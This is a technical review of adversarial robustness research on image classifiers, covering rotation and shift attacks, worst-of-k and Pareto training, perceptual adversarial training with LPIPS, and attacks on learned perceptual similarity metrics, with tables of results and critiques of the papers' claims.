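Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifts of up to roughly 10% of the image size, or three pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on their 299-pixel ImageNet images. They filled the gaps at the edges with black pixels. They searched for damaging transformations in three ways.

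- The gradient attack starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 PGD steps on the three parameters.
- The worst-of-10 attack tries ten random transformations and keeps the one with the highest loss.
- Grid search tries every combination of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction, 775 transformations in all.

The table gives accuracies in per cent. "Random" means one random transformation per image, and "augmented" means every training image received a random rotation and shift.

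| Network | Clean | Random | Gradient attack | Worst-of-10 | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6 | 60.9 | 62.7 | 20.1 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 90.0 | 90.9 | 85.9 | 79.9 | 58.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 80.2 | 58.3 | 33.2 | 19.4 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0 | 63.4 | 63.1 | 47.8 | 31.4 |
| ImageNet, augmented | 66.0 | 68.6 | 66.1 | 50.6 | 32.9 |
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3 | 94.2 | 79.8 | 73.3 | 26.0 |
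| MNIST, L∞-trained | 98.7 | 88.0 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 1.2 |

Against the ordinary CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy about as much as one random transformation. Trying ten random transformations lowered it much more and requires only the network's outputs.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss as a function of angle and shift and found many separate peaks, most of them low. An attacker who follows the gradient uphill from a random starting point therefore usually stops at a low peak. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. A network can also fail at one angle, succeed at the next few, and then fail again.

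PGD works better inside an L∞ ball, where earlier experiments found that different local maxima of the loss tend to have similar values. Rotations seem to be harder for PGD because they have few parameters, but this also makes exhaustive search practical. In an L∞ ball, trying only two settings for each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 colour values would take 2^3,072 attempts.

Even grid search skips some rotations and shifts, because its angles are two degrees apart and its shifts are 1.5 pixels apart on CIFAR-10 and 12 pixels apart on ImageNet. A finer grid could only lower the accuracies, and those on ImageNet could probably fall further.

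Rotation also pushes parts of the image out of the frame, which could explain some of the errors. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by training and evaluating networks on images padded with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view. Under grid search, the accuracy of ordinary networks still fell to 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet, so lost content isn't the main cause.

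### Random augmentation and worst-of-10 training

The obvious defence is to rotate and shift the training images at random. In experiments by Engstrom and colleagues, this raised accuracy under grid search from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet. They describe the benefit as marginal on both datasets, but their results support that only for ImageNet.

Augmentation lowers the average loss over the allowed transformations, while an attacker needs only one that makes the network fail. Suppose a network fails on 5% of the transformations of an image. A random transformation causes a failure once in 20 tries on average, and these failures add little to the training loss. But a grid search over 775 transformations would almost certainly find one of them.

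This doesn't explain why augmentation worked so much worse on ImageNet. One clue is that the augmented ImageNet network scored 45.7% under a grid search over shifts alone, while the ordinary network scored 60.4%. Ordinary ImageNet training already uses random crops, which teach some tolerance of shifts, and a network trained without them scored 45.2%. The added augmentation may therefore have removed most of the benefit of cropping. The augmentation also lowered clean accuracy by ten points.

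Worst-of-k training targets the damaging transformations directly. For each training image, the trainer does the following.

1. Draw k random transformations from the allowed range. Engstrom and colleagues used k = 10.
2. Run the network on all k transformed copies.
3. Update the weights using only the copy with the highest loss.

If 5% of transformations fool the network, ten draws include at least one of them about 40% of the time. The method needs ten forward passes and one backward pass where ordinary training needs one of each, so training takes about six times as long. Using the full grid instead would multiply the training time by several hundred.

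Engstrom and colleagues also tested a defence that does not change training. At test time, the defender makes several copies of the input, randomly rotates each by up to 15 degrees and shifts it by up to 5% of the image size, then chooses the class that the network predicts most often. This voting helps when damaging transformations are rare, because a small further rotation usually moves the image away from them. The table gives percentage accuracy under grid search, with and without voting.

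| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, voting | ImageNet | ImageNet, voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.8 | 7.9 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| Random augmentation | 58.9 | 69.7 | 32.9 | 44.5 |
| Worst-of-10 | 69.2 | 77.3 | 52.8 | 56.5 |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 71.2 | 81.5 | 50.2 | 56.2 |

The wider range allows 40 degrees and shifts of about 13%. It helped on CIFAR-10 and slightly hurt on ImageNet.

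Worst-of-10 training barely reduced clean accuracy. The ImageNet network scored 76.1% on unaltered images, about the same as the ordinary network, whereas L∞ training usually lowers clean accuracy by many points. Voting is less reliable. It reduced the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's clean accuracy from 92.6% to 80.4%, because that network had not learned to handle even small rotations, and it lowered the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy under attack.

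Robustness to rotation can also depend on how the software fills the empty corners. On CIFAR-10, Engstrom and colleagues trained one network on randomly transformed images with black corners. Its accuracy under grid search was 59.9% when the attack also left black corners, but 40.6% when the attack filled them with a mirror image of the picture. A network trained with mirrored corners had the opposite weakness, scoring 54.0% with mirrored corners and 41.5% with black ones. Training on both kinds gave 57.0% with black corners and 52.6% with mirrored ones. The mismatch lowered accuracy by between 12 and 19 points, even though both attacks rotate and shift by the same amounts and a person would hardly care about the difference.

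### What L∞ training does to spatial robustness

Under grid search over rotations and shifts, L∞ training raised accuracy only from 2.8% to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and lowered it from 26.0% to 1.2% on MNIST. Almost all of the MNIST loss came from shifts. Accuracy under shifts alone dropped from 89.8% to 34.1%, while accuracy under rotations alone stayed near 71%. Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2, which proves a conflict between L∞ and spatial robustness in a toy problem, fits the MNIST result better than the CIFAR-10 one.

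The gradient attack leads to the wrong conclusion on both datasets. Under this attack, L∞ training appeared to cut rotation robustness on CIFAR-10 almost in half, from 62.7% to 33.2%, and to improve it slightly on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, this is probably because L∞ training smooths the network's loss, which makes the gradient attack more effective. An undefended network can then look more robust to rotation than an L∞-trained one just because the attack fails on it more often.

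Sun and colleagues found that robustness to whole-image transformations tended to fall as robustness to pixel changes rose, but they attacked with a few gradient steps and no grid search. At least some of the decline they measured on CIFAR-10 could therefore come from the attack rather than the network.

### Balancing the losses along a Pareto front

Sun and colleagues propose a training method that balances four losses: L₀ on clean images, L₁ under an L∞ PGD attack, L₂ under a flow attack and L₃ under whole-image transformations. A network is Pareto optimal if no change to its weights can lower one of these losses without raising another. The Pareto front is the set of all such networks, and the trainer chooses one based on how much clean accuracy they are willing to give up.

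Their method, Pareto adversarial training, minimises the weighted sum α₀L₀ + α₁L₁ + α₂L₂ + α₃L₃ and recomputes the weights α for every batch. The weights are the ones that minimise

Σᵢ Σⱼ E[ (αᵢLᵢ − αⱼLⱼ)² ],

subject to three conditions: no weight is negative, the weights add up to 1, and α₁E[L₁] + α₂E[L₂] + α₃E[L₃] equals a number r that the trainer picks. A larger r shifts weight from clean images to attacked ones.

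Suppose the four losses are constant across batches at 0.5, 2, 1 and 2. With r = 0.75, the best weights are 0.5, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125, which make every weighted loss equal to 0.25. Larger losses therefore get less weight. The MAX strategy does the reverse, training only on the most damaging attack, so Pareto training seems better suited to raising average accuracy than union accuracy.

Sun and colleagues scored each CIFAR-10 network by its mean accuracy over attacks of four different lengths. These are the results, in per cent.

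| Training | L∞ | Flow | Whole-image transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 9.3 | 57.3 |
| L∞ only | 70.2 | 72.3 | 18.9 |
| MAX | 52.0 | 85.3 | 40.1 |
| AVG | 49.7 | 79.9 | 65.0 |
| Pareto, r = 4.0 | 51.7 | 80.4 | 66.4 |

The Pareto network beats AVG by a total of 3.9 points across the three columns, an average of 1.3 per attack. The totals are 7.2 points on MNIST and 2.0 on Caltech-256. Sun and colleagues do not report union accuracy.

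The last column is the weakest evidence. The undefended network scores 57.3% in it, which suggests that the attack misses most of the damaging transformations. The attack uses 3 to 15 gradient steps over six parameters, which cover scaling, cropping, rotation and shifts. Sun and colleagues argue, with plots, that optimising a flow and a whole-image transformation together gives a smoother loss surface, but that argument doesn't apply to the scores in this column, which come from the whole-image attack alone. A grid search over rotations and shifts would show whether the attack misses damaging ones.

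The method has a stronger case when one training attack is much too strong. With the L∞ training radius at 16/255, AVG's clean accuracy was 56.4%, while Pareto training with r = 4.0 kept 71.7%. Accuracy under L∞ and flow attacks was within 1.5 points of AVG's, and accuracy under whole-image transformations was 8.3 points higher. The automatic weights evidently stop the L∞ loss from dominating, which would be useful to a trainer who doesn't know how to set the attack sizes. (The total scores that Sun and colleagues give for this experiment look about 67 points higher than those in the main comparison, but only because they did not subtract the ordinary network's score this time.)

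### Attacks that mix two types of change

Union accuracy is measured against an attacker who picks one type of change for each image. An attacker could also rotate the image slightly and then add a little noise. Tramèr and Boneh model this with an affine adversary, who divides a fixed budget between two perturbation sets S₁ and S₂. For each image, the attacker chooses a β between 0 and 1 and combines a change from S₁ scaled by β with a change from S₂ scaled by 1 − β. With β = ½, an L∞ radius of 4/255 and the usual rotation limits, the attacker may change each colour value by 2/255, rotate by 15 degrees and shift by 1.5 pixels.

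For a linear classifier, an attack that mixes two norms can never do more damage than the stronger of its two parts. This is Tramèr and Boneh's Claim 3, and it follows from the averaging argument behind E-AT.

This argument fails for rotations because rotating by half the angle can do more than half the damage. Theorem 4 uses the toy problem with one strong feature and many weak ones, where a spatial attacker can move the strong feature to one of N positions. For a linear classifier whose largest weight is on the strong feature, Tramèr and Boneh construct an input that is classified correctly under either attack alone but not under a mixture of the two.

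1. Write D for the most that the L∞ attacker can lower the score, which is ε‖w‖₁. Choose an input with a score of 1.1D. After the best L∞ attack, the score is still 0.1D, and the answer doesn't change.
2. Choose the features so that the most damaging move swaps the strong feature with its immediate neighbour and lowers the score by exactly D. After this attack too, the score is 0.1D.
3. The swap involves only two of the N positions, so the mixing attacker can set β = 2/N and still make it. This leaves a fraction 1 − 2/N of the L∞ budget.
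4. The two changes together lower the score by D + (1 − 2/N)D. With N = 49 the score ends at about −0.86D, and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

The theorem shows that the mixing attacker does strictly better than the union attacker, but not by how much, so Tramèr and Boneh measured the difference on networks trained with MAX on both types of attack. Accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset and attacks | Union | Mixture | Drop |
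|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation with translation | 65.7 | 56.0 | 9.7 |
| MNIST, L∞ and rotation with translation | 83.8 | 62.6 | 21.2 |

These drops agree with the theory for linear classifiers, if the three-point drop for two norms counts as small. The spatial drops could be underestimates, because the attacker tried only random rotations and shifts of each image, ran an L∞ attack on each and kept the worst result. The spatial part of the union attack searched the transformations exhaustively.

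An attacker can also use several attacks at full strength instead of dividing a budget between them. Engstrom and colleagues combined L∞ changes with the full range of rotations and shifts, and found that the two attacks reduced accuracy roughly additively. A network with a union accuracy of 65.7% may therefore classify fewer than 65.7% of images correctly when an attacker combines the same methods.

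### Training on composed and semantic changes

A natural response is to train on combinations. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung et al., 2023) trains on images altered by a chain of changes in hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation plus an L∞ perturbation, each at its full allowed strength. The attack also searches for the most damaging order, because the order can change the image. For example, suppose a colour value is 0.9, the brightness change adds 0.2 and the contrast change multiplies by 0.7. Brightening first raises the value to its maximum of 1, and the contrast change then reduces it to 0.7. The opposite order gives 0.83. The attack adjusts each component with gradient steps, so the objection to other gradient searches over rotations applies here too.

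The fine-tuning experiments by Wang and colleagues cover a wider range of changes, one at a time, including whirlpools, kaleidoscope patterns, and shifts in hue, saturation and brightness. Their L∞-trained starting network averaged 35.9% accuracy on the 18 semantic attacks, but this is little evidence of how well L∞ training transfers, because they adjusted the attack sizes until most of the accuracies fell between 20% and 60%. They repeatedly multiplied each attack's size by the sum of the network's accuracy under that attack and an adjustable constant, so attacks that were harmless at first grew until they lowered accuracy.

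The sizes were the same for every training method, so comparisons between methods are more informative. After fine-tuning, CAS averaged 50.7% on the semantic attacks and E-AT averaged 50.1%, with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.3 points. Choosing the attack at random gave 49.0%, only slightly less. The choice of method therefore mattered much less than whether training included semantic attacks at all.

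Wang and colleagues also added the semantic attacks to training in six groups of three, always alongside the three norms, and measured accuracy on every group at each stage. Average accuracy over all the attacks rose steadily. Accuracy on glitches, kaleidoscope patterns and blur improved clearly once that group was added, but accuracy on snow, striped noise and JPEG artefacts barely changed when other groups were added. Adding edge, fog and texture attacks slightly reduced accuracy on prison bars, whirlpools and polka dots, which were not yet in training. Training on more attacks can therefore make a network slightly weaker against an attack it has not trained on, even as its average accuracy improves.

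## Training against a learned measure of visual similarity

Training on more attack types covers only the types that someone has thought to add. An alternative is to define the perturbation set by how different the altered image looks to a person, whatever kind of change produced it. Laidlaw and colleagues do this in perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which replaces the norm ball with a ball measured by LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), a distance that compares a neural network's internal activations on two images.

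### Pixel size and visible size

Let d* be the true perceptual distance between two images, meaning how different they look to people. People cannot tell two images apart when d* is below some threshold, and the ideal perturbation set would contain every change below it. Small norm-bounded changes, slight warps and mild recolourings lie almost entirely inside this set. A sticker over part of the picture falls outside it, because people see the sticker even though they still recognise the object.

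Nobody can compute d*, and pixel norms are a poor substitute. Laidlaw and colleagues generated adversarial examples on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, with five attacks: L∞, L2, the flow attack StAdv, the colour attack ReColorAdv, and an attack on the image's JPEG-compressed form. The L∞ and L2 distances from the original images differed greatly between attacks, while the LPIPS distances were similar. An LPIPS ball of moderate radius can contain all five kinds of example, which no L∞ ball of usable radius would.

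This argument is limited because an LPIPS ball that contains all five kinds of example also contains many other altered images, which the network must classify correctly too. Only experiments can show how much this requirement lowers accuracy.

### From activations to a distance

Zhang and colleagues introduced LPIPS in 2018. The calculation has four steps.

1. Run both images through an image classifier and record its activations at several layers. Each layer gives a grid of positions, with a list of numbers, one per channel, at each position.
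2. Rescale the list at each position so that its Euclidean length is 1.
3. Divide each layer's values by √(wh), where w and h are the width and height of its grid, so that a large grid does not count for more than a small one.
4. Join the values from all the layers into one long vector, φ(x), and take the Euclidean distance between the two vectors:

d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂.

The original version also gives each channel a weight fitted to human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave the weights out because the distance agrees well with human vision without them.

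They prefer to calculate the distance with five layers of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. A distance of 0.5 means that the squared differences add up to 0.25. If the five layers contribute equally, the activation vector at a typical position rotates by about 13 degrees at that distance, and by about 26 degrees at a distance of 1.

The neural perceptual threat model for an image x is the set of images x̃ with d(x, x̃) ≤ ε, where d is a distance measured by a neural network. An image in this set is an adversarial example if the classifier gets it wrong. The attack is "self-bounded" if the classifier under attack also measures the distance, and "externally bounded" if a separate network does.

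### Two attacks inside the LPIPS ball

PGD requires finding the steepest step and the nearest allowed point. Both are easy to find in a norm ball but hard in an LPIPS ball, whose shape depends on a neural network, so Perceptual PGD approximates them.

1. Linearise. Near the current image, replace the loss and φ with straight-line approximations. If J is the matrix of φ's derivatives with respect to the colour values, a small step δ changes φ by about Jδ. The task is then to maximise ∇L·δ while keeping ‖Jδ‖₂ at or below a step size η.
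2. Solve. The best step is δ = η (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇L / ‖(J⁺)ᵀ∇L‖₂, where J⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse for matrices that are not square.
3. Project. If the new image lies outside the LPIPS ball, bring it back.

The factor (JᵀJ)⁻¹ directs the step towards changes that barely affect the LPIPS distance. Suppose an image has only two colour values, the loss rises equally fast with both, and φ is three times as sensitive to the first as to the second. The best step then changes the second value nine times as much as the first. This step raises the loss 1.67 times as much as a step of the same LPIPS size that changes both values equally.

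For a CIFAR-10 image, JᵀJ is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix, which would take too long to invert at every step. Laidlaw and colleagues instead run five iterations of the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors. They tried two projection techniques. One moves the image straight back towards the original, and the other uses Newton's method to look for a close point inside the ball. A PAT-trained ImageNet-100 network scored 45.2% under perceptual PGD with the first technique and 28.7% with the second.

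Their stronger attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), replaces the hard limit with a penalty. It maximises

L(f(x̃), y) − λ · max(0, d(x̃, x) − ε),

where L is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class. The penalty is zero inside the ball and grows in proportion to the distance outside it. The attack starts with λ = 0.01 and runs five rounds of gradient steps. If a round ends outside the ball, λ becomes ten times larger for the next. A final projection corrects any remaining overshoot.

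At test time, each round of LPA has 40 steps, so the attack runs the network forward about 400 times per image, which is far too slow for training. Fast-LPA runs a single round of ten steps and raises λ from 1 to 10 over those steps. In the self-bounded case, it needs 21 forward and 11 backward passes, compared with ten of each for ordinary PGD. It also omits the projection, so its results can fall outside the ball and it cannot be used to test robustness.

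### How well LPIPS matches human judgement

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the distance against human judgments in a study on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small paid tasks. Participants saw an ImageNet-100 photograph and an altered version of it in random order, for one second each with a quarter-second blank between them, then said whether the two were the same or different. The study covered seven attacks at three sizes each and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 image pairs, or five per pair. Some pairs were identical as a check, and participants called 4.1% of those different.

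The table gives results at the middle size. The last column is the attack's success rate against a network trained on that attack.

| Attack | Pairs called different | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| L∞, 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L2, 4.7 | 12% | 59.0% |
| JPEG | 16% | 25.2% |
| StAdv | 17% | 34.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 42% | 30.8% |
| Perceptual PGD, LPIPS 0.5 | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA, LPIPS 0.5 | 27% | 98.4% |

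LPIPS distance computed with AlexNet had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of pairs that participants called different. Even with a randomly initialized network, LPIPS distance tracked their answers better than the L2 norm did. This matters for self-bounded training because the classifier has to measure distances from the first epoch.

The 0.94 correlation was calculated from averages, with one mean distance and one share of answers for each attack at each size. It shows that LPIPS ranks groups of images well, but the correlation for individual images is probably lower. In one counterexample from the table, participants noticed LPA's changes three times as often as Perceptual PGD's, even though both attacks had the same LPIPS limit of 0.5. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA's examples as imperceptible, which is hard to reconcile with participants noticing the changes 27% of the time,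 against a baseline of 4.1%.

### Self-bounded and externally bounded training

PAT uses the adversarial training formula with an LPIPS ball as the perturbation set and Fast-LPA as the attack. In the self-bounded version, the set changes during training because the classifier also defines the distance. In principle, the classifier could lower its loss by making its activations more sensitive, which would leave fewer images inside the ball. There is little sign of this in the results, since both versions performed similarly when Laidlaw and colleagues gave them training limits of comparable size.

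The trainer attacks only images that the network already classifies correctly, which saves time and protects clean accuracy. Attacking every image lowered the self-bounded network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.4% to 74.5%, but raised its union accuracy from 21.9% to 26.8%.

The next table compares ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10. The radii are 8/255 for L∞ and 1 for L2, and the limit for LPA is an AlexNet LPIPS distance of 0.5. Average and union accuracy cover the four attacks in the middle columns. All figures are percentages.

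| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Average | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 | 31.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 | 37.2 | 4.0 | 0.3 |
| All four, mean loss (AVG) | 86.8 | 39.9 | 39.6 | 20.3 | 64.8 | 41.2 | 14.7 | 1.1 |
| All four, worst loss (MAX) | 84.0 | 25.7 | 30.5 | 40.0 | 63.8 | 40.0 | 21.4 | 1.1 |
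| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 | 71.0 | 45.6 | 21.9 | 2.1 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 71.6 | 28.7 | 33.3 | 64.5 | 67.5 | 48.5 | 27.8 | 9.8 |

Self-bounded PAT matches the union accuracy of MAX, which was trained on all four test attacks, and trains in about a quarter of the time. AlexNet-bounded PAT has another six points of union accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 12 points below MAX's. Manifold regularization, a defence that doesn't use adversarial examples, reached 21.2% union accuracy and 72.1% clean accuracy. Both PAT networks have about 30% accuracy under L∞ attacks, compared with 49% for the network trained only against L∞ attacks.

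Surprisingly, PAT also did better than the specialists under StAdv and ReColorAdv, even though each specialist trains on exactly the attack it faces. The reason seems to be that the specialists' training attacks were too small. When Laidlaw and colleagues doubled the specialists' training radii, their accuracy rose from 53.9% to 76.1% under StAdv and from 65.0% to 81.2% under ReColorAdv, well above PAT's.

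The results on ImageNet-100 are stronger. The test used the middle sizes from the human study, and the union covers five attacks.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | JPEG | StAdv | ReColorAdv | Average | Union | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 22.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 39.5 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| One of the five at random | 78.6 | 38.3 | 26.4 | 61.3 | 1.4 | 32.5 | 32.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
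| PAT, self-bounded | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 46.4 | 32.5 | 2.4 |
| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 75.7 | 46.8 | 41.0 | 55.9 | 39.0 | 40.8 | 44.7 | 25.5 | 1.6 |

AlexNet-bounded PAT is within half a point of L2 training on clean accuracy and has about the same accuracy under L∞, L2 and JPEG attacks. It is 16 points better under StAdv and ten points better under ReColorAdv. This is the best evidence in the paper that an LPIPS ball covers attacks that an L2 ball misses, because PAT makes these gains with almost no loss of accuracy elsewhere. The table omits MAX and AVG, the strongest alternatives to PAT on CIFAR-10, because they would have taken too long to train on ImageNet-100.

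Laidlaw and colleagues also report unseen mean accuracy, but the figures for the rival methods look too low. On CIFAR-10, the network trained against L∞ attacks has accuracies of 19.2%, 4.8% and 54.5% on its three unseen attacks. The mean is 26.2%, but the paper gives 19.6%, which is the sum divided by four. The means for the other networks trained against a single attack follow the same pattern. On ImageNet-100, dividing correctly raises the mean for L2 training from 31.5% to about 39% and cuts self-bounded PAT's lead from 15 points to seven. The union accuracies don't have this problem.

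### How much depends on the radius

PAT's union accuracy on CIFAR-10 is sensitive to the size of the training attacks. Fast-LPA often exceeds its limit, which improves union accuracy. When Laidlaw and colleagues projected the training images back within the limit, self-bounded PAT's union accuracy fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Lowering the limit from 0.5 to 0.4 without projection gave 4.9%. For AlexNet-bounded PAT, lowering the limit from 1 to 0.7 reduced union accuracy from 27.8% to 16.7% but raised clean accuracy to 80.0%.

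They chose the two limits with the test attacks in mind. The average test attack had an LPIPS distance of 1.13 when measured with AlexNet and 0.88 when measured with a PAT-trained ResNet-50, and they cite this difference as the reason for training with a limit of 1 for AlexNet and 0.5 for the ResNet-50. So although training included none of the test attack types, the sizes of those attacks influenced the limits. A defender who knows nothing about the coming attack can't set the limit this way, and on CIFAR-10 a modest error in the limit removes most of the benefit.

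### Accuracy under LPA

The most obvious objection to PAT is its results against LPA, in the last column of both tables. LPA cuts the accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network to 9.8% and that of the best ImageNet-100 network to 2.4%. On CIFAR-10, the distance limit in the test was half the limit in AlexNet-bounded training. Unless training and testing used differently trained copies of AlexNet to measure distance, the network is not robust even well within its training limit. Fast-LPA's ten steps evidently miss many of the damaging images that the full attack finds.

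Laidlaw and colleagues consider LPA a useful stress test because the networks that resisted it best also had the best union and unseen mean accuracies. In practice, PAT gives partial robustness to several familiar attacks but does not defend against every change that people overlook. That is still useful if attackers use those familiar attacks, but one who has the network's weights and can run LPA will fool the network on at least nine images in ten.

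Laidlaw and colleagues also found that nearly every ImageNet-100 image vulnerable to L2 or StAdv attacks was vulnerable to LPA, and presented this as support for the idea that the LPIPS ball encompasses the sets of changes allowed by the other two attacks. The low LPA scores weaken this argument, because an attack that succeeds on almost every image will break nearly all the images that any other attack breaks, whether or not the sets of changes overlap.

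### Eight attacks that neither method trained on

Croce and Hein independently tested PAT alongside networks trained on norm-bounded attacks. They used eight attacks, each optimised to cause errors, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images: changes to at most 18 pixels, a 5 × 5 patch, a one-pixel frame around the image, fog, snow, striped noise, elastic warps and JPEG changes. The table gives percentages and includes E-AT, which trains only on L1 and L∞ attacks.

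| Attack | L∞ training | L1 training | PAT | MAX | E-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 81.9 | 83.5 | 82.6 | 80.1 | 79.1 |
| 18 pixels | 7.3 | 40.9 | 23.3 | 35.1 | 39.5 |
| Patch | 21.6 | 41.3 | 37.9 | 34.6 | 37.7 |
| Frame | 26.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 32.7 | 30.5 |
| Fog | 36.0 | 35.6 | 53.5 | 34.5 | 34.8 |
| Snow | 35.9 | 20.6 | 25.6 | 35.0 | 33.4 |
| Striped noise | 52.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
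| Elastic warps | 59.4 | 53.3 | 53.5 | 58.5 | 58.6 |
| JPEG | 5.1 | 25.5 | 13.7 | 33.5 | 38.7 |
| **Average** | 30.5 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 39.7 | 40.4 |
| **Union** | 2.0 | 8.6 | 8.0 | 15.3 | 15.9 |

E-AT has twice PAT's union accuracy and leads it by 6.5 points on average. PAT does no better overall than training on L1 alone. With 1,000 images, the standard error of each union figure is about one point, so chance does not explain the gap in union accuracy between E-AT and PAT.

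The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the PAT network is a ResNet-50, while the others are 28-layer wide residual networks (WideResNet-28-10), and a wider network might have helped PAT. Second, the results depend on the choice of attacks. Three of the eight change a few pixels drastically, which suits methods that train on L1, and PAT was never meant to cover visible patches. Without those three, PAT averages 37.6% and E-AT 43.1%. Without the JPEG attack as well, the averages are 43.6% and 44.3%. PAT's one clear win is on fog, and its large losses are on sparse and JPEG changes. Croce and Hein did not test StAdv or ReColorAdv, the two attacks on which PAT had its largest leads in its own paper.

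In a second experiment, Croce and Hein compared networks with the same architecture. They attacked three ResNet-50s, one trained with PAT, one on L∞ and one on L2, in three norms at the usual CIFAR-10 radii. Union accuracy was 27.7% for PAT, 23.0% for the L2 network and 5.0% for the L∞ network, so PAT spreads robustness more evenly across the norms than training on L∞ or L2 alone. After three epochs of fine-tuning with E-AT, the networks reached 42.3%, 41.7% and 43.4% respectively, and PAT no longer had an advantage.

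These results suggest that, on CIFAR-10, training on two very different norms protects against unseen attacks at least as well as training on LPIPS. The evidence in favour of LPIPS comes mainly from warps and colour changes of the kinds that Laidlaw and colleagues tested.

### Attacks on the distance itself

LPIPS comes from a neural network, so an attacker can fool it, just as they can fool the classifier. It can assign a large distance to a change that people can't see, in which case the change falls outside the LPIPS ball and PAT never trains on it. It can also assign a small distance to a change that people notice. The ball then includes pictures that look different, and training on them may teach the network to ignore a meaningful change.

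Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, demonstrated the first kind of error. They searched for L∞ changes of at most 0.05 that moved LPIPS as far as possible, and nearly every image in the ImageNet-100 validation set ended up at an LPIPS distance of more than 0.5 from its original. They call these changes nearly imperceptible, but 0.05 is about 13/255, and participants in Laidlaw and colleagues' study noticed L∞ changes of 8/255 in 39% of pairs, so some of the large distances may be right. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) provides independent evidence that LPIPS and similar measures can be fooled. It reports that they often switch which image they rate as more similar after a change that leaves human opinion the same.

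Ghazanfari and colleagues then built R-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS whose weights they fitted to human judgements with adversarial training. PAT's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell almost to zero against perceptual PGD and LPA when they used R-LPIPS to limit the attacks' perturbations.

| Network | Perceptual PGD, LPIPS | LPA, LPIPS | Perceptual PGD, R-LPIPS | LPA, R-LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAT, self-bounded | 13.1% | 2.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
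| PAT, AlexNet-bounded | 26.6% | 9.8% | 4.3% | 0.2% |

They conclude that stronger attacks easily break the defence, but they set the limit at 0.5 for both distances, and 0.5 doesn't represent the same size of change in each. In their own measurements, R-LPIPS gave much smaller values than LPIPS for the same altered images, so its limit of 0.5 probably allows larger changes. Their examples look unaltered, but a fair comparison would need a human study like the one for LPIPS to set both limits at the same level of visibility. The drop under LPA also starts from an already low figure.

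Newer distances are no safer from attack. DreamSim combines three large vision networks and predicts better than LPIPS which of two variations of a picture people find closer to the original. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) reports that DreamSim agreed with people on 96.2% of such choices. Adversarial changes to the original picture cut this to 46.3% at an L2 length of 0.5 and to 0.9% at a length of 2. Guessing would give 50%, so with the larger change the attacker could reverse almost any judgement.

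LipSim gives up some agreement with human judgments of similarity in exchange for a provable guarantee. Changing the input by an L2 length r changes its network's output by at most r, so the distance between two images can change by no more than the length of the perturbation. One version agreed with people on 85.6% of choices, and on 72.2% under attacks of length 2. The certified figures are lower, even for much smaller perturbations. With settings that favour robustness, 66.4% of choices were provably safe at a length of 0.14 and 23.5% at 0.42. A distance like this could replace LPIPS in PAT, but the guarantee would cover only the distance, not the classifier.

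### Newer distances and attacks

Progress since then has come partly from adversarially training the distance itself. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) started from CLIP, a model that places images and their captions in a shared space, where the angle between two images measures their similarity. They fine-tuned its image network to place images altered within an L∞ ball of radius 4/255 close to where the original CLIP places the unaltered images. For one of their networks, agreement with human choices on the data used for DreamSim rose from 85.1% to 91.1% without attacks and from 0% to 71.8% under L∞ attacks.

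Robustness also carried over to an attack not used in training. Under L2 changes of length 3, agreement with human judgements rose from 0.1% to 70.6%, almost as high as under L∞. Adversarial training also improved performance on clean images, which is rare. The gain was smaller on an older set of human judgements about distorted image patches, where the same network agreed with people on 74.1% of clean choices but only 20.3% under L∞ attacks and 16.5% under L2. None of these distances is both accurate and robust to attack on every kind of image.

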